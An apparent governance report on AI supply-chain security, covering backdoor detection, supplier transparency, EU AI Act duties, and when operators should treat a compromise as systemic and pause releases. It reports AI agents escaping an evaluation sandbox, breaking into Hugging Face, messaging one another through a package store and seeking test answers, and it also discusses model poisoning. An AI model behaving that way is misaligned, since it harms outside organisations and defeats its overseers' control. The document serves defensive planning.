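Goldwasser and colleagues thought that a backdoor planted by poisoning data would probably be detectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) later proved a related result for attacks where the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the answers in poisoned examples. Training can install such a rule only if it is learnable, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an operator usually gets only after an attack, so the result is more useful for cleaning up after an incident than for deciding what to buy.

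### What provenance adds, and when that matters

Provenance does little against a dishonest supplier. The company in the bank example could provide an accurate list of its training data, because it tampered with something else. Provenance is more useful against outsiders, if it is specific. If a supplier reports that all its fine-tuning data came from one contractor, the operator knows whose staff could have poisoned it. If the supplier reports only "text from the public web", the operator can rule out almost nobody, because 250 documents are enough to poison a model.

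Customers also need to know a model's lineage to run the best available tests. Khilar's and Bulut's methods both compare a model with the one it was fine-tuned from, and Bulut's also needs a description of what the fine-tuning was for. Customers can't use either method if the supplier won't name the base model. The retailer can use both on its own fine-tuned version of Alder-8B, but not on Alder-8B itself, because there is no earlier model to compare it with.

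Suppose one fine-tuned model in 1,000 has a backdoor. At the detection rates in Bulut's main test, about one in 6,600 of the models that pass would still have one. That is a useful improvement for the retailer, which can lose at most €35,000. For a model that sets doses in forty hospitals, the starting rate is unknown, because attackers are much more likely to target the pumps than a model picked at random. A vendor without the base model could not run the test.

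The premise about Tier 3 risk is a value judgement. It doesn't cover parts such as the pump system's charts, which isolation has already moved to a lower tier. Refusing components that can still cause Tier 3 harm seems right.

### Whether the rule bans everything or nothing

The rule requires evidence from suppliers, who differ enormously in how much they give, so it can distinguish between frontier models even though all of them are black boxes. If it required somebody to understand the network's internals, it would ban every frontier model or, once everyone had been granted an exception, none.

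Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose:

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Mean of all 13 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| xAI and Midjourney | 14 each |

The mean score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell 17 points from 2024, partly because the researchers had made some indicators stricter. Companies that publish weights scored higher on average, but DeepSeek and Alibaba show that publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. Training data remained a weak area. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. The paper suggests that large companies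 want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

An operator should treat these scores as a reason to ask a supplier questions, not as an assessment of the supplier. The scored models are now old. They include OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The scores also count only what a company discloses publicly, and a customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement.

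The objection still has some force at Tier 3. If no leading developer will both describe its training data and let an auditor examine its training systems, the rule bars every leading model from setting doses. The hospitals could still use those models to summarise notes for a doctor to check, and the vendor could build its dosing software on a smaller model from a more open supplier. The software might then be less accurate, and anyone who claims that refusing a component does more harm than using it would have to count that loss.

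The rule could also fail to ban anything if operators accepted any document as evidence. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI companies' published policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Phrases such as "may consider" made it hard to tell what a company had promised or whether it had done it. Someone buying a dosing model should therefore insist on answers about that model, starting with who can change its weights and whether any auditor has examined the systems used to train it.

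### What the AI Act makes suppliers disclose

The EU's AI Act entitles some operators to part of this information. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must explain what the model can and can't do. It must also include the items listed in an annex, such as the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected it, where applicable. The developer must also publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market then.

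Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, but their developers still have to publish the summary. If Alder's licence qualifies, the retailer would get the summary and could not demand more. The summary describes the data only in broad terms, such as by naming the most heavily crawled websites, so 250 poisoned documents on a small site would not show up in it.

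Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with components, tools or services to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. People who publish free software are exempt, unless they publish a general-purpose model, so the volunteers behind the unit converter would have no such obligation to the pump vendor. If a customer turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must cooperate and hand over information, unless it had clearly ruled out that use.

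Article 25 is one of the high-risk rules, so it applies to listed uses from December 2027. Approving purchases on credit probably counts as credit scoring, which is a listed use. If so, the retailer will need a written agreement from that date with the supplier of any model used in those decisions.

Both articles protect trade secrets, and neither gives the customer a right to audit the supplier. They exist to help companies comply with the Act, and compliance takes less information than judging whether somebody has tampered with a model. A supplier could satisfy both articles and still be a black-box vendor under the draft.

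### What compensating controls leave uncovered

The draft gives audit rights and independent assurance as examples of compensating controls. These suit a closed service, but a black-box supplier by definition refuses them, so the operator has to rely on measures it can take alone.

**Isolation** limits what a component can reach, but operators can get it wrong without noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. Operators can catch such a misconfiguration by having a harmless program try to reach the internet from inside the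 isolated system, and stopping the system if the program connects. Even perfect isolation doesn't block the component's answers, and an attacker may need only those.

Narrow permissions matter most for agents. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Nobody had tampered with the model, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. A backdoored model could misuse an unnecessary permission in the same way. Removing unnecessary permissions doesn't prevent misuse of those the job requires, such as the retailer's assistant's permission to approve credit. The €5,000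 daily cap limits the damage from that misuse but doesn't prevent it.

Output checks catch results that break a rule, such as a dose outside the safe range. They miss plausible wrong answers, so catching those depends on human review. Suppose staff review a random 2% of credit approvals. If an attacker uses a backdoor to get 10 approvals, the chance that staff review at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. For 100 approvals, it is about 87%. Staff would also have to recognise the approval as wrong, which is hard if the application looks ordinary.

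A second supplier's model can check the first one's answers, and it helps most when the two have nothing in common. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor that a particular attacker can use. If the chances are independent, the attacker can fool both in 1 case in 10,000. If a fifth of each model's risk comes from data they share, the probability is

0.2% + (0.8%)² ≈ 0.21%,

or 21 cases in 10,000. Sharing is likely, since most large models learn from the same public web and some products that look unrelated have the same base model. Separate base models may not be enough either: *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports a form of data poisoning that carried over from one base model to another and survived filtering.

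For the pumps, a standard dosing formula is probably a better check on the language model than another language model would be. The formula takes a few lines of code, which a pharmacist can read and check, and it has no training data for anyone to poison. It won't cover every patient, but when its result differs from the model's, the pump can hold the dose until a nurse reviews it.

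## When a compromise is systemic

An operator that finds a tampered component normally replaces it and keeps everything else running. This works if the damage is confined to one system and the operator can recognise a sound replacement. If either condition fails, the compromise is systemic. At Tier 3, the draft standard from AI + Quantum Ethics & Standards requires operators to be ready to pause where a compromise could be systemic, so they need to recognise one early.

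### Two tests

A compromise is systemic if it meets either the sharing test or the trust test. It meets the sharing test if many systems use the affected component and an attacker could reach all of them through it. It meets the trust test if the operator can no longer tell sound components from tampered ones. For example, if an attacker publishes a malicious version of a library that the infusion pumps in all forty hospitals install automatically, the compromise is systemic because of its reach, even though everyone may soon know which version is bad. If a thief copies the key that the pump vendor uses to sign its software, and nobody knows when, the compromise meets the trust test. Perhaps only one bad file exists, but a valid signature no longer shows that a file is safe, so the operator has to suspect every signed file.

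Some events look similar but meet neither test. If an administrator at one hospital secretly changes its dose limits, a patient could die, but the other 39 hospitals are unaffected and the approved settings are on file. An outage can stop many systems without any tampering. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, but the update was genuine and customers soon knew which file to delete. An unexploited vulnerability is not a compromise, however many systems contain it, though an operator without good logs may be unable to show that nobody has exploited it.

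### The arithmetic of sharing

Suppose an operator has ten systems that reach outside models through a gateway such as LiteLLM, and each gateway has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year.

| | One shared gateway | Ten independent gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one system fails | 2% | 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 2% | 0.02¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| Expected failures per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |

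The expected number of failures is the same, so the choice depends on how much worse ten failures at once would be than ten separate ones. Suppose staff can cover for one failed system at a cost of €100,000, but losing all ten together would cost €3 million. Average annual losses would then be 0.02 × €3 million = €60,000 with the shared gateway and about 0.2 × €100,000 = €20,000 with separate gateways, ignoring the rare years in which two or more of the separate gateways fail.

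Sharing can still be the better choice, because a security team can defend one gateway more thoroughly than ten. In this example, the shared gateway becomes cheaper once its yearly risk of compromise falls below about 0.7%. Separate gateways are also a bad idea when even a single failure is intolerable. For instance, if ten gateways each hold a key to the same patient database, an attacker can get in by compromising any one of them.

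The chance that all ten gateways fail is tiny only if they fail independently. Suppose a quarter of each gateway's 2% risc comes from a library that all ten contain. The chance that all ten fail in the same year then rises to about 0.5%, which is a quarter of the risk the operator was trying to avoid by maintaining ten products. The chance that at least one fails drops only from 18% to 14%.

Suppliers are rarely independent of one another, because products from competing companies may contain the same free library, run in the same cloud or derive from the same base model. Suppliers' bills of materials might reveal these shared dependencies, which brand names don't. Within its own organisation, an operator can find shared components by sorting its component registers by the number of systems that use each one. A component's tier doesn't show this number.

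### How concentrated the suppliers are

Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had about 30% of the world cloud market in 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. If software suppliers chose their hosts in those proportions, two suppliers picked at random would have the same host about 15% of the time (0.30² + 0.20² + 0.13² ≈ 0.15). An operator that buys from a second supplier as a backup should therefore ask which cloud host that supplier uses.

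Most Python projects install their packages from PyPI, and most JavaScript projects from the npm registry. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2019 that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. They also found that an attacker could put malware into most of npm's packages by taking over a very small number of maintainers' accounts.

The evidence is less direct for model hubs. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and popular loading libraries fetch from it by default, so an engineer who types only a model's name gets Hugging Face's copy. But operators depend on a hub less constantly than on a cloud provider, because they need it only when they download something. A copy already in their own storage is safe from a later breach of the hub.

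### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on dozens of servers there, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Customers rely on a hub for a model's weights, tokenizer and loading code, for the hashes of those files, and for the record of which account published them. An intruder with enough access could change all of these together, so the hub's own hashes would no longer be a reliable check. Stolen accounts are another risk. OpenAI reported that the agents also found 14 Hugging Face credentials with write access exposed on the internet.

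Hugging Face published its first findings on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are apps that users host on the site. It had verified its own container images and published packages as clean, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. Its fuller report of 27 July, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), adds that the agents accessed five customer datasets that were apparently connected with the test the agents were taking. The company found no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages affected.

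The images and packages matched their expected hashes, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. This is good evidence that they were not altered, if the agents could not change the list of expected hashes. The agents had obtained permission to write to source code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change there. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly warns that this finding is limited because it depends on which records the company examined. For hosted models, the finding of "no evidence of tampering" is weaker than a matching hash. A model's publishers are best placed to check it because they should still have the original file.

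Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It switched to an open-weight model on its own servers and now advises others to have one ready. An operator that plans to check components with a hosted model should test in advance whether the provider will allow it.

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July without knowing whose they were. On 16 July it still thought the attacker might be using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity in its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials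 it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realised only then that its own models were responsible.

That was seven days after the attack ended and nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, puts the delay at ten days, which fits the date of OpenAI's public statement, 21 July. During that time, nobody could rule out an attacker who wanted to plant backdoors in popular models. The agents turned out to be looking for the answers to their test, which makes such tampering less likely, but Hugging Face had to start checking its systems without knowing that.

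The breach met the sharing test because a very large number of systems get components from the hub, even though no altered model is known to have reached any of them. By contrast, when the agents ran code on Modal, a cloud company, they got in through a customer's unsecured program, and Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI (2026) makes the same distinction, calling the Hugging Face breach "platform-level" and the use of four accounts on other services "account-level".

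Whether the breach met the trust test depended on the customer. If the retailer had recorded the hash of Alder-8B in June, it could have hashed its stored copy again on 16 July and cleared the model without help from Hugging Face. An operator that first downloaded a model on 12 July had no earlier hash to compare. Until it got one directly from the publisher, or checked a signature made with a key kept outside the hub, it had to rely on Hugging Face's assurance that the file was sound. For that operator, the compromise was systemic on both tests, at least for a few days.

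### Early signs

Suppliers often begin by disclosing that their publishing credentials were stolen. The operator should ask what else those credentials could publish, because the announcement may omit compromised packages that nobody has noticed yet. It should then search its registers for everything the stolen account could have changed.

**Self-spreading packages** can turn one theft into hundreds. In October 2026 an attacker put a credential-stealing worm into version 0.5.144 of tensorlake, an npm package for building on the Tensorlake cloud service. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes how the worm looked up which other packages a victim could publish and released infected versions of them. The same campaign had compromised hundreds of npm packages in an August wave. Once a package is known to spread this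 way, an operator should assume that the sharing test is met rather than wait for a count.

The worm also checked whether the victim had revoked a stolen GitHub token. If so, it ran more code from the attacker, which was probably destructive. The worm could stay on a machine after the victim removed the package, so the victim should disconnect the infected machine before revoking anything.

A compromised build or signing system is the clearest sign that the trust test is met. Someone pushed the malicious tensorlake files to the project's real repository under a maintainer's name, and the project's own release process published them about a day later. The worm could also attach Sigstore provenance to the versions it republished. New signatures from a compromised release system are weak evidence that a release can be trusted until the supplier has rebuilt that system.

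**If the time of entry is unknown**, the operator has no version it can safely return to. Hugging Face could date the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July, which made copies from before that date a reasonable baseline. If a supplier knows only when it discovered the intruder, the operator has to return to a version from before the earliest time the intruder could have got in. If a key leaked, that time is the day of the leak, even if the first known misuse came months later.

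### Whether anyone can know in time

One objection is that people recognise a systemic compromise only in hindsight. This has some support: Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. A team at OpenAI noticed agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents crashed an internal package store. Staff treated this as a security incident, removed the exposed credentials, rebuilt the store and resumed the evaluations. The leaders in charge of the response didn't know that the agents had been using the store to pass messages to one another, so the crash looked like an outage with a limited security problem when it was part of something much larger.

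OpenAI has since concluded that acting on earlier signals could have prevented the breach (Constantin, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Several monitoring systems at Hugging Face also raised alerts during the attack, but according to noze, nobody connected them or gave them a high enough priority. Both companies had useful information before the worst of the damage. Their failure to act on it is partly understandable, because package stores often crash for ordinary reasons and nobody can treat every crash as an attack.

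How far a compromise spread is known only in hindsight, but an operator can apply the two tests without knowing it. An operator can prepare for the sharing test before any attack by counting how many of its systems use each component. An operator with only one system can't count everyone else's, but a hub's download figures give a rough idea of how widely a component is used. The trust test concerns what the operator can verify today, so it doesn't require knowing the attacker's identity or motive. Hugging Face's customers could have applied both tests on 16 July, five days before OpenAI came forward.

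Classifying a breach as systemic early will sometimes prove too cautious. An operator that did so on 16 July would have learned on 27 July that Hugging Face had found no altered models. If it had spent those eleven days using stored copies, comparing hashes and replacing its tokens, the false alarm would have done little harm. Shutting down the pumps at forty hospitals on the same evidence would have been a serious mistake. An early classification should therefore be provisional, with a review date and a note of the supporting evidence. Hugging Face corrected parts of its own report after publication, including how long the attack had lasted and what the five datasets contained.

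## Pause readiness and the decision to stop releases

An operator that suspects a systemic compromise can often limit the damage by pausing releases until it knows which components are sound. Pause readiness is the tested ability to do this quickly, having agreed in advance who can order a pause, what it covers and when releases can resume. Staying ready takes some planning and a few practice runs a year. An actual pause can be far more disruptive, so an operator may be right to stay ready for years without pausing.

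### What to stop

Suppose the volunteers behind a library in the infusion pump software report that a thief copied their signing key. The pump vendor could stop any of four things:

| Action | What stops | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze incoming updates | New versions of outside components | Nothing tampered has entered the vendor's systems yet |
| Stop releases | New pump software going to hospitals | A tampered component may be on the build server but not in the pumps |
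| Withdraw the system | Pumps taking doses from the software | A tampered component may already be setting doses |
| Halt training | Work on the next dosing model | The suspect component handles training data or weights |

Stopping releases does not protect a patient whose pump already runs a tampered version, and it can delay the corrected one. For a few days, freezing incoming updates is the least disruptive of the four measures, because the vendor can keep releasing software built from components it stored earlier. It makes sense to freeze updates as soon as the report arrives and to decide on the other measures after checking the register and the build logs. Withdrawing the software requires a substitute. If nurses can set doses by hand for a week, the hospitals can switch the software off. Otherwise they are probably better off going back to an earlier version.

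### The draft's pause procedure

The draft standard from AI + Quantum Ethics & Standards leaves the details of its Tier 3 readiness requirement to a companion page, *Escalation, Pause, and Moratorium Mechanisms*. That page defines escalation as a required review by someone more senior before work continues, a pause as a temporary stop to one defined activity, and a moratorium as a stop with no end date that lasts until explicit conditions are met.

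The page lists seven triggers: a security finding that could cause severe harm at scale, loss of control over a deployed system, a quantum advance that weakens widely used encryption, use that violates people's rights, severe discrimination that only a redesign could fix, wider access that makes misuse easier, and a threat of systemic disruption. None of them mentions supply chain compromise, which is odd because the readiness requirement is meant to address it.

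Three of the triggers can cover a supply chain compromise. If pumps at forty hospitals automatically install a malicious library, that is a security finding that could cause severe harm at scale, and it may also threaten systemic disruption. The loss-of-control trigger applies when operators cannot reliably stop a system or roll it back, as when a vendor no longer knows which earlier version is sound. But a stolen key that nobody has yet misused might not meet any of the three, and staff could lose a day arguing about whether it does.

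The vendor should therefore write its own trigger. Another companion page, *Continuous Monitoring, Incident Response, and Harm Remediation*, already requires operators at Tiers 2 and 3 to define incident classes and criteria for pausing, and the trigger can go there. For the pump vendor, it might read: "Hold all releases if a supplier reports the theft of a credential that could have been used to change anything in our build, or if a file in the build fails its hash check and nobody can explain why within an hour."

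Four parties must be able to start a pause at Tiers 2 and 3: the person responsible for safety or security, the system's owner, any independent auditors, and the governance body. All of them may be unavailable at night or on a weekend. The draft does not forbid giving the power to more people, so the vendor could let any on-call engineer start a hold of a few hours. The vendor should be stricter about ending a pause, because restarting is riskier and the draft has no rule on who may do it. Since the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI has been revising its rules to make clear who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

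Operators must prohibit retaliation against anyone who starts a pause in good faith. They must also contain the problem immediately, for example by disabling a feature or rolling back to an earlier version. Tier 3 also requires a review with outside stakeholders, but the vendor should contain the problem without waiting for the review, which could take weeks.

The decision record covers the evidence, the systems and versions affected, the planned fixes and their timing, the remaining risk, and who decided. For the stolen key, it might read: "The library's developers reported on 3 March that their key leaked on or after 9 January. Versions 6.2 and 6.3 of our software contain the library. We will release nothing new except dose-safety fixes built without the library. We expect to rebuild both versions from reviewed source by 8 March. Until then, eleven hospitals could be running a tampered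 6.3, with range checks limiting the dose. The head of safety made this decision. The next review is on 5 March."

A pause has to be limited to the smallest set of activities that must stop to reduce the harm, unless evidence justifies more. If the vendor's own signing key leaks, even the smallest effective pause would cover everything signed with that key. A temporary pause also needs regular reviews and a target date for deciding whether to restart. The vendor can extend the pause if the checks aren't finished by then.

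Finally, the operator has to state the conditions for resuming and the evidence that would satisfy them. If nobody can state any, the system should stay paused until somebody can, or the operator should give up the activity. The conditions need to address the cause of the pause. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 once it had rebuilt the package store that its agents had crashed. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents were using the rebuilt store to reach the internet again on 8 July, the day the rebuild was complete. Requiring that a test agent try and fail to reach the internet through the store would have had a better chance of exposing the problem than requiring only that the store be running again.

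### When a pause is worth its cost

The draft calls for containment in proportion to risk but offers no way to weigh the risk against the cost of waiting. One way is to compare expected losses. Let

- p be the chance that the next release is compromised
- q be the share of compromises that checking during the pause would catch
- L be the loss if a compromised release ships
- T be the number of days of delay
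- c be the cost of each day, including the harm from security fixes that customers don't receive.

Releasing at once has an expected loss of pL. Pausing costs Tc, plus p(1 − q)L for the compromises that the checks miss. The pause is therefore cheaper when

p × q × L > T × c.

Suppose a company sells a gateway that stores its customers' keys to AI services. Its checks would catch 80% of compromises, a malicious release would do $50 million of damage, and the checks would delay the release by five days at $100,000 a day. Of that daily cost, $70,000 is lost business. The other $30,000 comes from a flaw that the new release would fix: each day there is a 0.1% chance that somebody exploits it and does $30 million of damage. The break-even value of p is

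(5 × $100,000) / (0.8 × $50 million) = 1.25%.

If the company thinks the chance of a compromise is above one in 80, it should pause.

L should include only the harm that a pause could prevent. If the company would run the same checks after release and recall a bad version on the fifth day, L is the damage up to the recall plus whatever the recall can't undo. For a gateway, the recall would lower L only slightly, because stolen credentials can be used well before then. After LiteLLM's malicious release in October, somebody was trying out stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours.

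**Uncertainty about p.** Nobody at the company will know p exactly. Suppose staff think there is a 90% chance that an intruder stayed out of the build system, in which case p is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that the intruder got in, in which case p is 30%. The average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. For a single decision only the average matters, so the company should pause, although the likelier story puts p far below the break-even. If half a day with the logs would show which story is true, there is a better choice than either releasing or pausing for the full five days:

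| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release at once | $1.55 million |
| Pause for five days | $0.81 million |
| Hold for half a day, then pause for five days only if the intruder got in | $0.45 million |

The short hold is cheapest because nine times out of ten it ends the same day.

**Irreversible harm** raises L and lowers the break-even. If a malicious release for the infusion pumps would do harm valued at $2 billion, and the other figures stay the same, the break-even falls to about 0.03%, or one in 3,200. Even releases with no warning signs may carry more risk than that. If so, the vendor should run the checks before every release instead of waiting for an alarm. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if the held release corrects a dosing error, so c has to include harm to patients. People who object to putting a price on deaths can still accept that the vendor should wait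 when good evidence is only hours away, because it can end a pause later but cannot undo a dose.

**A partial pause** often beats a complete one. Suppose the gateway company holds back only the releases that contain the suspect component. This costs $20,000 a day and covers 90% of the risk. The break-even is then

(5 × $20,000) / (0.8 × 0.9 × $50 million) ≈ 0.28%.

Holding back everything else costs another $400,000 over the five days and covers the remaining 10% of the risk, which is worth it only if p is above 10%. The partial pause is best when p is between 0.28% and 10%. That wide range is a good argument for the draft's preference for the smallest sufficient scope.

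The rule also helps identify pauses that would achieve little. If the company suspects a backdoor in a model's weights and its tests would catch only 5% of such backdoors, the break-even rises to 20%. The company would usually do better to go back to an earlier model or remove the model's permissions than to spend five days on tests that would probably miss the backdoor.

Clean results are a reason to resume releases, but they don't rule out a compromise. If p, the chance of a compromise, starts at 3.1% and checks that catch 80% of compromises find nothing, p falls to about 0.6%. A sixth day of checks would then be worthwhile only if it caught about a third of the compromises that the first five days missed. If staff have already used their best tests, they probably can't expect to catch that many, and the company should resume releases.

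### Ubuntu, LiteLLM and OpenAI

| | Ubuntu, 2024 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A backdoored library on the build machines | Two malicious releases | The Hugging Face intrusion, and signs that a coming model might be a critical cyber risk |
| Scope | One beta release | All new releases | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment |
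| Length | 7 days | About 6 days | Two weeks, with the largest planned run held for longer |
| Test for resuming | Every affected program rebuilt on new machines | Code and release process confirmed safe | Each piece of work meets a new security standard |

The backdoor in XZ Utils, the compression tool that "Jia Tan" had helped to maintain, was found by luck. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported on 29 March that he had investigated why remote logins were using so much processing power on some test systems. Part of the backdoor was only in the packaged release files, so a reviewer who read the public code repository would not have seen all of it.

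Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, was about to publish a beta of its 24.04 release. The compromised library had not reached its daily test images or any supported release, according to Ubuntu's *Xz/liblzma security update*. But since 26 February it had been present on the build machines for every package built for ordinary PC processors. A contributor to the forum thread *What's happening in Noble repositories?* explained that the team was treating all of these packages as "tainted" because researchers were still analysing the malicious code and nobody yet knew what else it could do. A preliminary list contained 7,207 packages.

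Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, deleted the packages and rebuilt them on freshly set up machines. It moved the beta from 4 to 11 April, as announced in *Noble Numbat Beta delayed (xz/liblzma security update)* (2024). Larabel (2024) noted in *Ubuntu 24.04 Beta Delayed Due To XZ Nightmare* that there was no sign that any other package had been compromised. Linuxiac's *Ubuntu 24.04 LTS Beta Release Postponed Due to Security Concerns* (2024) reports that Debian also postponed an update to its operating system.

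This was a supply chain pause in the strict sense, and the decision rule supports it. Delaying a beta by a week does little harm, while a backdoor in Ubuntu could reach a huge number of servers. Rebuilding on clean machines removes almost anything that a compromised build machine could have inserted, so q was high, although a rebuild would not remove malicious code from a package's own source. The team had 13 days to work between Freund's report and the new date, but T was only seven days because it counts only the delay to the beta. The rebuild also inconvenienced some testers, who could not install programs while it was under way because the packages no longer matched one another.

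LiteLLM's pause in March 2026 was also a supply chain pause. After the malicious releases of 24 March, LiteLLM stopped all new releases until it could complete a wider review and confirm that its release process was safe. It published a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt pipeline on 30 March. During the pause, it compared earlier releases, back to version 1.78.0, with their source code and published a list of clean versions with their hashes. This gave customers safe versions to run, which made waiting much easier for them.

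Dholakia and Jaff named three causes: the Trivy scanner was not pinned to a fixed version, every build step shared one environment, and long-lived publishing credentials were available in it. LiteLLM replaced the credentials, deleted about 6,000 old code branches that an attacker might have used, and had outside security researchers review its recent releases. "Confirm the release process is safe" is still a vague condition. A more specific one would have barred releases until the scanner was pinned, ran in its own environment and could not read a publishing credential. Even that would not have prevented the attack in October, which began with a key that LiteLLM exposed in May, because a condition for resuming releases can address the last attack and any weaknesses found during the pause, but not later mistakes.

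OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that right after the Hugging Face intrusion, the company stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, gave staff time to strengthen the research systems and test them against attacks. Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

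Nobody had tampered with OpenAI's components before either pause. The agents in July exploited flaws in a package manager made by another company, but OpenAI was worried about what its own models would do. The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop very expensive work and restart it piece by piece, but not that it could quickly stop or recall a product its customers rely on, which OpenAI never tried to do.

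### Urgent fixes, false alarms and reluctant staff

A pause also holds back security fixes. The rule includes this risk in c, the daily cost of delay. If attackers start exploiting the gateway's flaw, and the daily chance of a $30 million loss rises from 0.1% to 2%, c rises from $100,000 to $670,000 and the break-even from 1.25% to about 8.4%. The company should then release the fix alone and leave the rest of the release paused. It can take the last version known to be sound, add a change small enough for two people to read in full, and build the result on a clean machine.

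An attacker who wants customers to stay on a flawed version could also provoke a pause by sending the company a convincing but false report that its build system is compromised. The best protection is to allow short holds on weak evidence and long pauses only on evidence the company has verified for itself. At the gateway company's costs, four false reports a year would cost $200,000 if each led to a half-day hold and $2 million if each led to a five-day pause.

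Attackers have at least as much reason to suppress a true alarm. In March, somebody reported the LiteLLM compromise in a public issue on the project's GitHub page. The owner's account closed it as "not planned", and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch, a company that had reported the malware to PyPI, inferred that the attackers controlled the author's accounts. An operator should therefore disregard a supplier's reassurance if it comes from an account that an attacker may control, and phone the supplier instead.

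Competition is a more serious obstacle to halting training than to stopping releases. After OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A developer that stops training for months while others continue may lose a lead it can't recover, and no contract or law compensates it for that loss. A supplier that delays a release by five days loses some sales, but it can estimate that loss and include it in c. Its rivals may well have the same problem, because a systemic compromise often comes through a component they share.

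Staff may hesitate to call a pause even when the figures favour one. At the gateway company's break-even, p × q is 1%, so only one pause in a hundred would reveal a compromise. A manager who judged pauses by their results would blame staff for the other 99, even though those decisions were also correct. A ban on retaliation prevents dismissal, but staff could still face a critical remark at their next salary review. The company can help by telling staff in advance what share of pauses it expects to reveal nothing, and by treating a long period without any pauses as a cause for concern.

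It can also make stopping the default. Under OpenAI's new rules, when monitoring software raises a highest-priority alert, on-call teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

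### A drill that tests readiness

The draft recommends periodic exercises in pausing, rolling back and coordinating teams. At Tier 3 they should be compulsory, because a vendor that has never practised its written plan hasn't shown that it can stop a release.

The pump vendor could hold its drill on a Friday afternoon, telling staff the month but not the date. A facilitator tells the on-call engineer that a supplier's signing key leaked at an unknown time. In the scenario, the head of safety is on a plane. The team then works on the real release systems, but with harmless test packages and one spare pump.

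1. The engineer starts a hold. The facilitator tries to publish a test package by every known route, including scheduled jobs and an administrator's account. All of them should refuse it.
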